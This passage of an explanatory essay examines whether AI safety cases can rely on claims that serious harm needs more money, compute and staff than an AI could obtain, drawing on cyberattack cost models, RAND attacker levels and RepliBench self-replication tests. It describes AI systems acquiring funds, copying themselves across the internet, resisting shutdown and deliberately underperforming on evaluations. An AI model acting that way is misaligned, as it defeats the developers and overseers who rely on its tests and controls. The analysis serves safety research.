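# How Much Money, Compute and Human Labour Serious Harms Require

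## Inability arguments and the claim that an AI lacks the resources to do harm

The resource requirements of a harm are the money, computing power ("compute") and human labour needed to cause it. For example, criminals who break into company networks pay for staff and servers, and governments that spread propaganda abroad pay writers. These requirements matter in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing damage, because if a serious harm takes more of these resources than an AI system could get, the system could not cause that harm, whatever it was trying to do.

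Inability arguments combine a claim about how many resources an AI system could acquire with a claim about how many resources harm requires. Only the claim about the AI system is new. People committed fraud and sabotaged infrastructure long before language models existed, and investigators have put figures on what a fair number of those operations required, so the claim about what harm requires can be checked against past cases.

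### Safety cases and the arguments inside them

Inability arguments belong in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry began using safety cases in 1965, and the method later spread to car-making, healthcare and high-rise building, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind now mention safety cases in their safety policies.

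*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to the most capable general-purpose AI models. It describes a safety case as having four parts: the objective the developer has to meet, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In the paper's example, the objective is a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. A system counts as unsafe until someone has made a convincing argument that it is safe, so a developer can't argue that its system lacks the resources to cause a harm if the resources required are unknown.

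In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort arguments that an AI system is safe into four types. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it could not do so given the restrictions its developer imposes, such as monitoring. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could do great damage but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developer intends. A deference argument is that credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe. In their analogy, a diamond may be safe from a robber because he is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference).

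To make an inability argument, a red team, meaning a group that plays the attacker, first lists the strategies by which the system, or a person using it, might cause the harm. For each strategy, the team designs a "proxy task", a harmless stand-in that any system able to carry out the strategy could also complete. The developers then train the system on human demonstrations of the task, in case it has a skill that it did not show at first, and test it again. If it still fails, they must also argue that it will not pick up the skill after release and that the red team has not missed a strategy that a real attacker would find. Clymer and colleagues concede that it is hard to show that no strategy was missed, because red teams inevitably miss some routes to harm. They therefore propose a margin of safety, in which the system should also fail much easier versions of the task.

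In 2024 developers could easily argue that their models were unable to cause serious harm. Clymer and colleagues wrote that the systems of that time seemed "utterly incapable" of unacceptable outcomes in any plausible setting. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) observed that developers largely relied on inability arguments, whether explicitly or not. In April 2025 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for deciding which models need safeguards, still said that the models' own limitations had so far made them safe to deploy, though the company expected this to change soon. That judgement no longer holds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction.

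Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as strong evidence while they last, but unlikely to hold up as AI advances. They thought a system that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities, including the ability to copy itself across the internet at a profit.

A developer that can no longer argue its system lacks the skill to cause serious harm can rely on control instead. OpenAI's framework points that way, since it requires safeguards once a model reaches the levels it calls High and Critical. The developer can also argue that the system, even if it has the skill, cannot cause serious harm because it cannot obtain the money, compute or human help that the harm needs. This is the acquisition-based inability claim.

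### Where the resources come in

Resources were part of the discussion from the beginning. In a table of example threats, Clymer and colleagues list an AI system that acquires destructive power on its own. Its strategy is to survive and replicate online, at a profit, until it has "accumulated significant financial resources". The matching proxy task is only to open an account by itself on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs.

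This row gives no figure for "significant" and treats destructive power as something money can straightforwardly buy. The table is only illustrative, so this is not a serious fault. But a real safety case based on this row would need a figure, and a reason to think that a system with less money than that is harmless.

OpenAI's framework has a similar entry, "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", which covers a system's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, "acquire resources to maintain and scale its own operations" and commit crimes that add up to severe harm. OpenAI treats this as a research topic and does not yet test every major model against a threshold for it, because it considers the account of how such a harm would happen too immature. OpenAI also tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome at the same scale, or for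 the same cost, with the tools of about 2021. By this definition, an AI system that makes an old harm much cheaper could count as creating a new one.

Written out, the acquisition-based claim has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Causing harm H takes at least resources R.
2. The AI system cannot obtain R.
3. So the AI system cannot cause H.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Whether a system could obtain R depends on such things as whether it could earn money, steal it, or persuade people to work for it, and the answer may change with each new model. The size of R does not depend on any one system. The premise tested here is the first, that H takes at least R.

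The premise is more demanding than it looks. Suppose that there are many strategies for causing H, and write c(s) for what strategy s costs. Then R can be no larger than the smallest c(s), and the whole claim comes to this:

A < min c(s)

where A is the most that the system could gather. Only the cheapest strategy matters. A long list of expensive attacks gives the premise some support, but it leaves open a cheap attack that nobody has tried or that nobody has recorded. A single well-documented cheap attack, on the other hand, is enough to bring R down to its price, provided that someone could still do the same thing today. This is a version of the red team's difficulty with missed strategies, and it is also why Goemans and colleagues would have developers test the easiest route to harm before any other. They call a consideration that would undercut a safety claim in this way a "defeater",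 and recommend that developers write the defeaters into the safety case.

In a safety case, R has to be the smallest amount of resources that gives more than a negligible chance of H, which may be much less than a typical successful attack uses. A developer who has promised to keep the probability of disaster below one in ten million a year, as in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, can't ignore an attack that needs few resources and works one time in a thousand, even though an attack that nearly always fails does not "cause H" in the ordinary sense.

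### What kind of inability this is

The claim that an AI is safe because it could not acquire enough compute does not fit neatly among the four types of argument. An inability argument, as Clymer and colleagues describe it, requires that the system be unable to cause a catastrophe even on unmonitored servers and with "access to substantial computation resources". The acquisition-based claim gives up the condition about compute. In the robber analogy, the diamond is safe because the robber, a grown man at liberty and without scruples, cannot afford a drill and nobody will lend him one.

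A developer who has shown that a model lacks some skill can expect the result to hold until someone retrains the model or finds a better way of using it. A claim that an attacker lacks the resources may also stop being true because the attack gets cheaper for reasons unconnected with the model, such as cheaper or better software from other people. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for AI tend to be made once, at release, whereas engineers in other industries keep theirs under review from design to decommissioning. This criticism applies more strongly to resource claims than to most others. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement in how people use the model, after which the developer must write a new one. A resource claim would need a similar allowance for falling prices.

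A person may also give the system the resources it needs. Clymer and colleagues count a catastrophe as caused by AI whether a system acts alone, a person misuses it, or the two work together. If a wealthy criminal or a government supplies the resources, it does not matter that the system could not obtain them itself. The amount required still matters, because it determines how many people could afford the attack. But the claim that a system cannot acquire resources protects only against systems that have to find their own, so a safety case that used it would need another argument for users with money.

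### How large a harm

Whether an AI lacks the resources to cause a harm H can't be settled until the size of H is specified. The most useful legal definition is in California's Senate Bill 53, the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

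According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, the harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model did one of several listed things. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists these as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, and escaping the control of its developer or user.

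"Materially contribute" is a low bar, because a model can contribute to a billion-dollar loss without having the resources to cause all of it. The single-incident condition makes the threshold harder to reach. A system that took $10,000 from each of 200,000 people in separate frauds would have taken $2 billion, but arguably no single incident in that series would come near the threshold.

New York has a comparable law, the RAISE Act. The Future of Privacy Forum compared it with California's law while RAISE was still a bill. That version had a narrower causal test, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. A developer could therefore fall outside it more easily than outside California's test, even for a harm of the same size.

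OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, at least a hundred times California's dollar figure. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the gravest risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms. It has since had to work with the legal definition as well. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how its practices fit the new laws, covers "foreseeable and material risks" in language close to California's.

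The higher bar may not last in its present form. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The existing levels remained in use during the rewrite. On 5 November, the company rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

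California's law uses "catastrophic" for harms far smaller than most researchers mean by the word. Buhl and colleagues mean tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Clymer and colleagues leave the threshold to whoever writes the safety case and suggest billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. From here on, "serious harm" means harm on roughly the scale in California's law, a billion dollars in damage or dozens of deaths, and "catastrophe" means thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

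The difference matters because each R applies only to a particular H. Someone who estimates an attacker's needs by thinking of a catastrophe may arrive at something like the budget of a state and wrongly conclude that a system without such a budget can do no serious harm. Even if a developer showed that nobody could kill thousands of people for less than $50 million, somebody might still be able to cause a billion-dollar loss for $50,000.

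## How the cost of an attack is counted

Any figure for R, whether $50,000 or $50 million, depends on what the estimator included, so honest estimates for the same attack can differ.

In early 2026, Anthropic used its new AI model to search for security flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total, and that the run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50. Both figures are correct, so someone could quote the lower one to alarm people or the higher one to calm them. The researchers add that the lower figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed.

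### Fixed cost, marginal cost and cost per success

The fixed cost of an attack is what the attacker must spend once, before any attempt, for instance on building tools or training staff. The marginal cost is what one further attempt costs after that. The expected cost per success is the total spending, failed attempts included, divided by the number of successes. One formula connects them:

cost per success = F/n + c/p

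Here F is the fixed cost, n is the number of successes it covers, c is the cost of one attempt, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

The term c/p is the average cost of repeating an attempt until it succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so an attack that works one time in four costs 4c on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio to compare language models and points out that it becomes infinite when p is zero. An attacker in that position lacks a skill, and more attempts will not help.

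In Anthropic's search, the average run cost at most $20 (c) and one run in a thousand found the most serious flaw (p), so the expected cost of finding that flaw (c/p) was at most $20,000. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If these count as successes too, and "several dozen" means about forty, each success cost at most $500 on average.

None of these figures includes F. The researchers had little to build because they reused a simple set-up from earlier exercises, but their salaries still cost money, and Anthropic hired outside contractors to check the reports before sending them out. If the preparation had cost $100,000, to take an illustrative figure, a team that wanted one flaw of this seriousness would have paid $120,000 for it, while a team that found a hundred would have paid $21,000 for each.

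The cost of succeeding at one stage of an attack can become a fixed cost at the next. Whoever finds a flaw can use it against many machines until someone repairs it, so the $20,000 becomes part of F for the attacks that follow. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a simple model of crime for profit. In the model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and working out how to use it. A program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to attack than one with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have had little reason to attack obscure software. The paper argues that AI could lower F far enough to change this.

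Some attacks take effort for each target, so attacking more people does not remove the cost per target. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes these from attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of targets. Attackers who must work on each target separately do best to pick unusually rich victims, but fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name. Knowing it may occasionally let an attacker into somebody's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

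This reasoning deters only attackers who need a profit, such as a criminal gang or an AI system that had to cover its own costs. It doesn't deter a government or an AI system funded by a rich user.

### An average cost is not a minimum budget

The expected cost per success is not the R of the acquisition-based claim, because an attacker can get lucky early. Someone who can afford k independent attempts has this chance of at least one success:

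1 − (1 − p)^k

If c is $20 and p is one in a thousand, as in Anthropic's search, $2,000 buys a hundred runs and a 9.5% chance of finding a flaw that serious. The full $20,000 buys a 63% chance, and a 95% chance takes about $60,000. Showing that an AI system could never get $20,000 would therefore not show that it could not find such a flaw. Under a limit as strict as the one Buhl and colleagues sketch, even a system with $2,000 matters a great deal.

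The fixed cost, F, can't be split up in this way. An attacker who can pay for only half the runs still has a fair chance of success, but one who can pay only half the price of an essential tool can't carry out the attack. If lack of money does stop some attackers, a large F is more likely to be the reason than the cost of runs, unless they can rent or steal what they can't buy.

Estimates of p also tend to be poor. One success in a thousand trials is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere between about one in 180 and one in 40,000. At $20 a run, the cost per success is between about $3,600 and $800,000. In this case the researchers also identified the success afterwards, as the worst flaw that turned up. Another thousand runs might have found three equally serious flaws or none.

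The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, and often they are not. If a program contains no flaw of the kind the attacker needs, every attempt will fail. Failed attempts may also cost more than successful ones, so c has to be an average over both. In one set of tests in *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an AI agent's most expensive failure cost $31.30 and its most expensive success cost $14.30.

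Prices also change over time. Erol and colleagues take the lowest c/p among the available models and a human expert, much as R is based on the cheapest strategy. New models can never raise this minimum for a fixed problem, because the old methods remain available, but the cost of an attack can rise as defenders repair flaws and old methods stop working.

### From a flaw to a harm

A flaw in a program still has to be turned into an attack, and most attacks do not cause serious harm. An estimate of the cost of causing a billion-dollar loss therefore has to use the chance of that loss as p and include spending on every step leading to it.

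Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, show how much the cost per flaw depends on whether one counts flaws that an AI model suspects, flaws that somebody has confirmed, or flaws that somebody has shown to be usable. The cost per confirmed flaw is the cost of generating and checking all the reports, divided by the number that turn out to be real. The cost per usable flaw also includes the work of proving that a flaw can do damage, and the total is divided by the smaller number of flaws shown to be usable.

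Labour can easily cost more than computing here. If a specialist on $100 an hour took two hours to check each of a thousand reports, checking would cost $200,000, ten times as much as the runs. That figure would be too high for a case like Anthropic's, where most runs need not end in a report and software does much of the checking. The model Pesoli and colleagues use is of defenders' work, and much of what they count is repairs and reports to software makers, which an attacker can skip.

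They also warn against confusing the cost of producing something with its market price. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys previously unknown flaws, reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone and up to $3 million for one into the Chrome browser. These prices reflect the method's reliability and exclusivity, the legal risk, and what else a buyer could use. Pesoli and colleagues call public price lists "imperfect market windows". The price is the cost for an attacker who buys the method, but it may be far too high an estimate for one with the skill to do the work.

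An attacker may not need a new software flaw. Verizon's 2025 breach report, which Pesoli and colleagues cite, traced 20% of breaches to software flaws and 22% to the abuse of passwords and other credentials. A break-in can therefore cost less than a new flaw.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) counts the cost of an attack phase by phase, from scouting the target to carrying out the final aim. The Google DeepMind team considers how much time, effort and knowledge each phase takes and how easily it can be repeated, using records of real breaches and experts' estimates of relative cost. They propose tracking a "basket" of typical attacks over time, as statisticians track a basket of groceries to measure inflation. Counting every phase is better than pricing a single step, because if a phase accounts for a fifth of the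 cost, an AI system that does it for nothing saves the attacker only a fifth, unless it also makes the remaining phases more likely to succeed. The method's weakness is its numbers, which the team itself calls "subjective and context-dependent".

### RAND's five levels of attacker

Another approach is to describe attackers by their means and leave the price of particular attacks open. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, did this for people who might steal an AI model. The American research organisation sorted operations into five "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5, in consultation with security and AI experts. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions:

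| Level | Staff, at most comparable to | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker already has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have access instead |
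| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The budgets cover only "the specific operation". Each definition treats what the attacker already owns separately, and at the higher levels this probably matters more than the money. At OC4, $10 million for 100 people over a year is $100,000 each, which would hardly pay an experienced specialist's salary in the United States, with nothing left for equipment. The figure makes sense mainly for an organisation that already has most of what it needs.

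Having $1 million would not by itself make an AI system an OC3 attacker. The system would also need to do the work of ten experienced professionals and have somewhere to attack from. A system that could do that work itself might need much less than $1 million.

RAND presents the scale as a simplification, because attackers vary independently in funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and prior access. OC3 covers the widest range, from a criminal gang to a disgruntled senior researcher who may have little money but already has inside access. The levels also don't measure harm, so they can't be used to work out what it would cost to cause a billion-dollar loss. RAND designed them for theft, and when it rated how feasible various methods were, it counted a method as successful if it directly helped the thief get closer to the model, even if the thief needed other methods to complete the theft.

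RAND also objects to the common practice of pricing an attack by adding up what its components would cost to buy or develop. Its example is an estimate that a way of running one's own code through Chrome costs $500,000. States maintain and reuse the tools they develop, so the marginal cost of an operation is far below its end-to-end cost, which includes developing the capability. In the formula, both F and n are large. If an agency spent $500,000 on a tool and succeeded with it fifty times, the tool would add $10,000 to the cost of each success.

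An AI system that started from nothing would face the end-to-end cost, so a state's marginal cost would understate what the system needed. But someone else may already have paid the fixed cost, F. RAND mentions a $180 cable that gives its user full remote control of a device, and the buyer pays only a small share of its design cost. Tools also leak, and anyone able to use a leaked tool avoids most of the fixed cost. In 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had obtained a trove of the CIA's hacking tools.

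### Where the figures come from

Attackers do not publish accounts, so their costs usually reach the public through people with other purposes.

The figures in indictments typically cover payments that investigators could trace, such as wages and server rental. Prosecutors can prove an offence without reconstructing the whole budget, so the figures often omit F and anything the accused paid for in cash or got from a friend. An indictment is also only an allegation, and a court may never test it if the accused live in a country that will not extradite them.

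Evidence from a trial is better because the defence can challenge it. But the parties generally argue far more about what the victims lost than about what the attacker spent. In American federal fraud cases, the size of the loss affects the sentence, so each side has a reason to push the figure in its favour, and the two may negotiate it as part of a guilty plea.

Leaked ledgers, contracts and chat logs come closest to real bookkeeping, since the attackers wrote them for their own use. But they tend to cover one organisation for a limited period, and whoever leaked them may have omitted or altered parts. A contract gives the price the customer paid, which includes the seller's profit.

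Governments announce sanctions in short notices that name people and companies and sometimes give the sums they handled. These sums are often money received, which readers may mistake for costs. The evidence behind the sums usually stays secret.

Dividing an official budget by a number of operations can give a misleading cost per attack. RAND cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a Defense Department allocation of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. That works out to $16 million per operation, but the estimate is worthless because the two numbers are nine years apart and may not cover the same agencies.

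AI developers' own tests are the most exact source for c and, with enough runs, for p, but they are also the furthest from a real attack. In Anthropic's search, the model worked on an isolated, undefended copy of the software. The company had a commercial interest in showing that the model was capable, and outsiders could check very little at the time of publication because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some undisclosed findings so that others could verify them later. An attacker's costs would also differ, because Anthropic had released the model only to selected partners and developers, so most attackers could not have bought those runs.

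Except for the tests, these sources cover only attacks that somebody noticed. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the public had never learned of the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they knew about, and most advanced intruders stay hidden for years. RAND concludes that relying on detected operations leads to underestimating what such attackers can do. Small failures also go unrecorded, which makes cheap attacks look more reliable than they are. The missing state operations probably affect the size of R less than any cheap attack that succeeded unnoticed would, though a billion-dollar loss is harder to overlook than a theft of data.

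## The view that money, compute and staff are a real barrier

On one view, R, the resources that serious harm takes, is more than a small attacker could gather. Nobody seems to have defended this view at length. People tend to assume it while arguing for something else, as Clymer and colleagues did when the AI system in their example had to save up money before it became dangerous. METR (2024), an American non-profit that tests AI systems, also started close to this view. When its researchers asked whether AI agents beyond human control could multiply, they at first thought the agents might struggle to earn enough to buy more hardware.

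The case for this view depends on three claims: that sustaining large-scale damage takes a lot of money, compute and staff, that great harm would be more common if it took few resources, and that developers can test whether an AI system can get money and compute.

### Scale and staying power

An attacker can send a forged email or break into a badly kept server for very little money, but doing a billion dollars of damage generally means reaching many victims, or a few very valuable ones, and continuing after they notice. Defenders close accounts, seize servers and repair software, and the attacker has to replace what they take away. Harm in the physical world also takes paid local workers to rent premises, move goods or collect cash.

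A simple model shows how the costs build up:

total cost = F + T(m + dv)

F is the fixed cost, as before, and T is the number of months the operation must last. The monthly running cost is m, the cost of rebuilding the whole operation from nothing is v, and d is the share of the operation that defenders destroy each month. If F is $100,000, m is $50,000, v is $200,000 and d is one half, the operation costs $250,000 for one month and $1.9 million for a year, of which $1.2 million replaces what defenders destroyed. If this is roughly right, much of the cost depends on defenders, and an attacker who can only just afford to start will be unable to keep the operation going.

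The best theoretical support for this argument comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay on a different subject by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they call "intelligence" a slippery concept and split it into capability and power. Capability is roughly how well a system performs tasks, and power is how much it can change in the world. They use the distinction to argue that human labour will not become superfluous even if AI becomes "superintelligent", and they expect people and organisations to keep most of the control.

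In *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, Dwarkesh recounts defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. Someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. But a president's power comes largely from an army, a treasury and officials who follow orders. An AI system could be far more capable than any president and have none of these. Other people own the money and the servers, so the system would have to persuade, pay or rob them to get either.

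Those who worry most about superintelligence reply that a capable enough system would soon acquire money, compute and staff. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish sees this as the central disagreement. One side treats more capable models as more powerful almost by definition, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume that capability brings power. For resources, the disagreement is about how quickly a system could turn its abilities into money.

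In METR's study, the researchers changed their minds and came to think that even fairly weak agents could earn significant revenue in many areas. Their example is business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get a company to pay the wrong account. METR calculated that AI agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of that market. The 5% is an assumption, and banks and rival criminals would resist. But a tenth of the sum would still exceed the $10 million that RAND allots to a standard operation by a leading state institution. In the formula, income has to be subtracted from m + dv, and an operation that earns more than its upkeep needs only enough money to get started.

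The argument also depends on T being large. Under California's law a single incident can be enough, and it may last only hours. Some attacks also use the victims' infrastructure. A worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, runs on its victims' computers and costs its author almost nothing to keep going.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI will change the economy slowly because firms have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation, but that an attacker can skip all of this. They base their case about misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society can absorb attacks. They recall that worms did billions of dollars of damage, and that for a short time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites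 and search engines. In their account, that period ended because of better software and better habits of repair, neither of which reduced attackers' resources.

They see more of an obstacle in biology. AI may make information easier to get, but an attacker still needs materials, access to specialised equipment and practical skills learned in a laboratory. Money helps more with the materials and equipment than with the skills. For nuclear weapons the obstacle is enriched uranium, which they call a bottleneck that is "genuinely hard to get around". These examples are good evidence that particular strategies are expensive, but the cheapest strategy may require neither a laboratory nor a reactor.

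Government spending is weak evidence for the same reason. RAND's top level allows for a thousand people and a billion dollars, but states also pay for secrecy and for control over what they damage, and an attacker who didn't care about those things wouldn't need to pay for them.

### Why great harms are rare

According to the argument from rarity, killing dozens of people or destroying a billion dollars' worth of property must cost more than $100,000. Such harms are rare, but if $100,000 were enough, they would happen constantly, because criminal gangs, armed movements and the occasional rich fanatic could all raise that sum.

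This argument is better than it may look because it doesn't depend on a list of possible attacks. Thousands of people with strong reasons to find a strategy that takes few resources have, in effect, been searching for decades, and if they had found one, the rest of the world would probably have noticed.

How much their failure proves depends on what else might explain it. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is roughly

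N × w × a × p

where N is the number of groups that could afford an attempt, w is the share of them that want to do harm on this scale, a is how many attempts each of those groups makes in a year, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Rarity shows that the product is small. The view that resources are the barrier needs N to be the small factor. Suppose instead that a thousand groups have the money, 1% of them want a massacre, each of those tries once in ten years, and one attempt in twenty works. The world would then see one success every twenty years, although a thousand groups could pay for it.

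The natural reply to the argument is therefore that w and a are small. Most criminals want money, and destroying a billion dollars of other people's property earns them nothing. An armed movement that wants territory or concessions may lose supporters if it kills indiscriminately, and its leaders have reason to fear government retaliation. People who want the harm and do not fear the consequences must still find others who feel the same, trust them, and keep the plan secret, and each new member might inform on them. More money would not reliably solve this last problem, because hired strangers are the most likely to talk, though someone who thinks resources are the barrier could still count it as a shortage of staff.

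One kind of evidence that could separate the two explanations is how the number of attacks changes after a method that needs fewer resources appears. Attacks should rise soon afterwards if a lack of resources was holding people back, and hardly change if a lack of motive was. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions two cases that favour the resource explanation. Terrorist attacks became widespread after the invention of dynamite, and teenagers carried out attacks on the early internet. Both cases suggest that some people already had the motive and lacked only the means. But neither comes with a count of attacks before and after, and many of those attacks must have fallen far short of serious harm. People willing to blow up a statue or crash a shopping site may not want to kill fifty people.

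Another test is to compare rich groups with poor ones. If money is the constraint, hostile groups with tens of millions of dollars should cause serious harm much more often than groups with tens of thousands, even after allowing for how violent their aims are. If the rich groups rarely cause serious harm either, something else is stopping them.

Court files, captured documents and interviews with former members could also show why plots ended. A plot that ran out of money supports the resource view, while one that ended because a member went to the police or the leaders forbade it supports the reply. Many well-funded attempts that failed would support neither, because they would mean that p was small, which points to a lack of skill or to good defences. Data on whether budgets rise with the severity of the harm would also help, since a group limited only by money would be expected to settle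 for the largest attack it could afford.

Why great harms are rare matters more for a safety case than for ordinary security. An inability argument assumes that the AI system has the motive to cause harm, so the relevant evidence comes from people who tried to cause great harm, not from the much larger number who never wanted to. The other restraints on people might not apply to an AI system either. It might not fear prison, and copies of one model would not have to recruit strangers. If great harms have been rare because they require a lot of money, compute and staff, an AI system would face the same barrier. But if the reasons were lack of motive, deterrence and the difficulty of conspiring, that rarity gives little reassurance about a system that had the motive and escaped the other restraints.

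### Testing whether a system can get money and compute

Even if R is uncertain, a developer could at least measure what resources a system can gather. Almost any expensive attack requires the attacker to obtain money, open accounts and rent machines. By testing those few steps, a developer could learn something about many attacks, including ones nobody has thought of. Most adults can buy computing time online, so a system that can't seems unlikely to manage a long criminal campaign alone. This supports basing a safety case on resources, but it doesn't establish how many resources serious harm requires.

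The best-known tests of this kind come from RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models. They measure skills that a system would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing the identity checks that financial services make on new customers and buying compute from a cloud provider.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at the early steps, obtaining money and compute, but struggled to copy themselves onto the compute and keep access to it.

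This pattern counts against the acquisition-based claim, which relies on systems failing at the early steps. It fits the argument from scale better, because the models were weak at staying in place.

The institute cautions that its tasks are simplified and that the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system would have to complete several steps in sequence without being caught. An average pass rate of 60% could also come from very different abilities. A model that passes every kind of task six times in ten will get through four steps in a row about 13% of the time, or 77% with three independent tries at each step. A model that always passes some kinds of task and always fails others may never get through all four. A bank that permanently rejects an applicant after one suspicious form also takes away the extra tries.

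Test results can also be too low. The institute says it may generally underestimate the most its models can do, and it has confirmed that models can deliberately underperform when told to. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no case of a model reasoning about this unprompted. A low score on obtaining money would still be weaker evidence than a poor test result for a vaccine or a brake, which cannot deliberately underperform.

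Clymer and colleagues point out that a deployed AI system can consist of millions of instances, and they want developers to assess what groups of instances could do together as well as what each could do alone. If a thousand instances could each earn $1,000 and pass the money to one another, they would have a million dollars between them, which is the budget RAND assigns to a criminal syndicate.

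A pass rate also doesn't measure how much a system could gather. To make the safety case, a developer has to compare A, the most the system could gather in dollars or hours of computing, with R. Someone who can rent one server may or may not be able to rent a thousand, and passing an identity check once does not show how much a system could earn through the account. METR's estimate for email fraud is in dollars, but it is based on an assumed market share, not on a test of what any agent can do.

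A developer would also have to repeat the tests as conditions outside the model changed. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new interfaces let the system carry out transactions rather than only read or analyse data. A model that could not move money in 2024 might be able to do so a year later without any further training.

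There is little newer evidence about money. The *Rogue AI Agent Tracker*, an unsigned website that is not a strong source, lists an AI agent that hired staff and managed a real café, and others that ran radio stations, had bank accounts and tried to find sponsors. It scores progress towards agents that cover their own costs at four out of ten. These cases suggest that an AI system can employ people and handle money when it operates openly and with its organisers' consent. But nobody was trying to shut these agents down, and if the organisers opened the accounts, the agents never had to pass the identity checks that RepliBench tests.

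## The view that modest sums already suffice

The opposing view is that a few thousand dollars can already be enough to cause serious harm, or soon will be. Most of its proponents argue this only for one field, usually cybercrime, or for technology over the long run, and they differ on whether R is already low or is falling but not yet low.

### One cheap route is enough

A developer who makes an inability argument has to show that every route to the harm is beyond the system's reach, so a critic needs to find only one that isn't. Even a careful developer will have some doubt about each route, and the doubts add up. Suppose there are twenty routes, and the developer is 99% sure of each one that it requires more resources than the system could gather. If the doubts are independent, the chance that the developer is right about all twenty is 0.99^20, or about 82%. With a hundred routes, it is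 about 37%.

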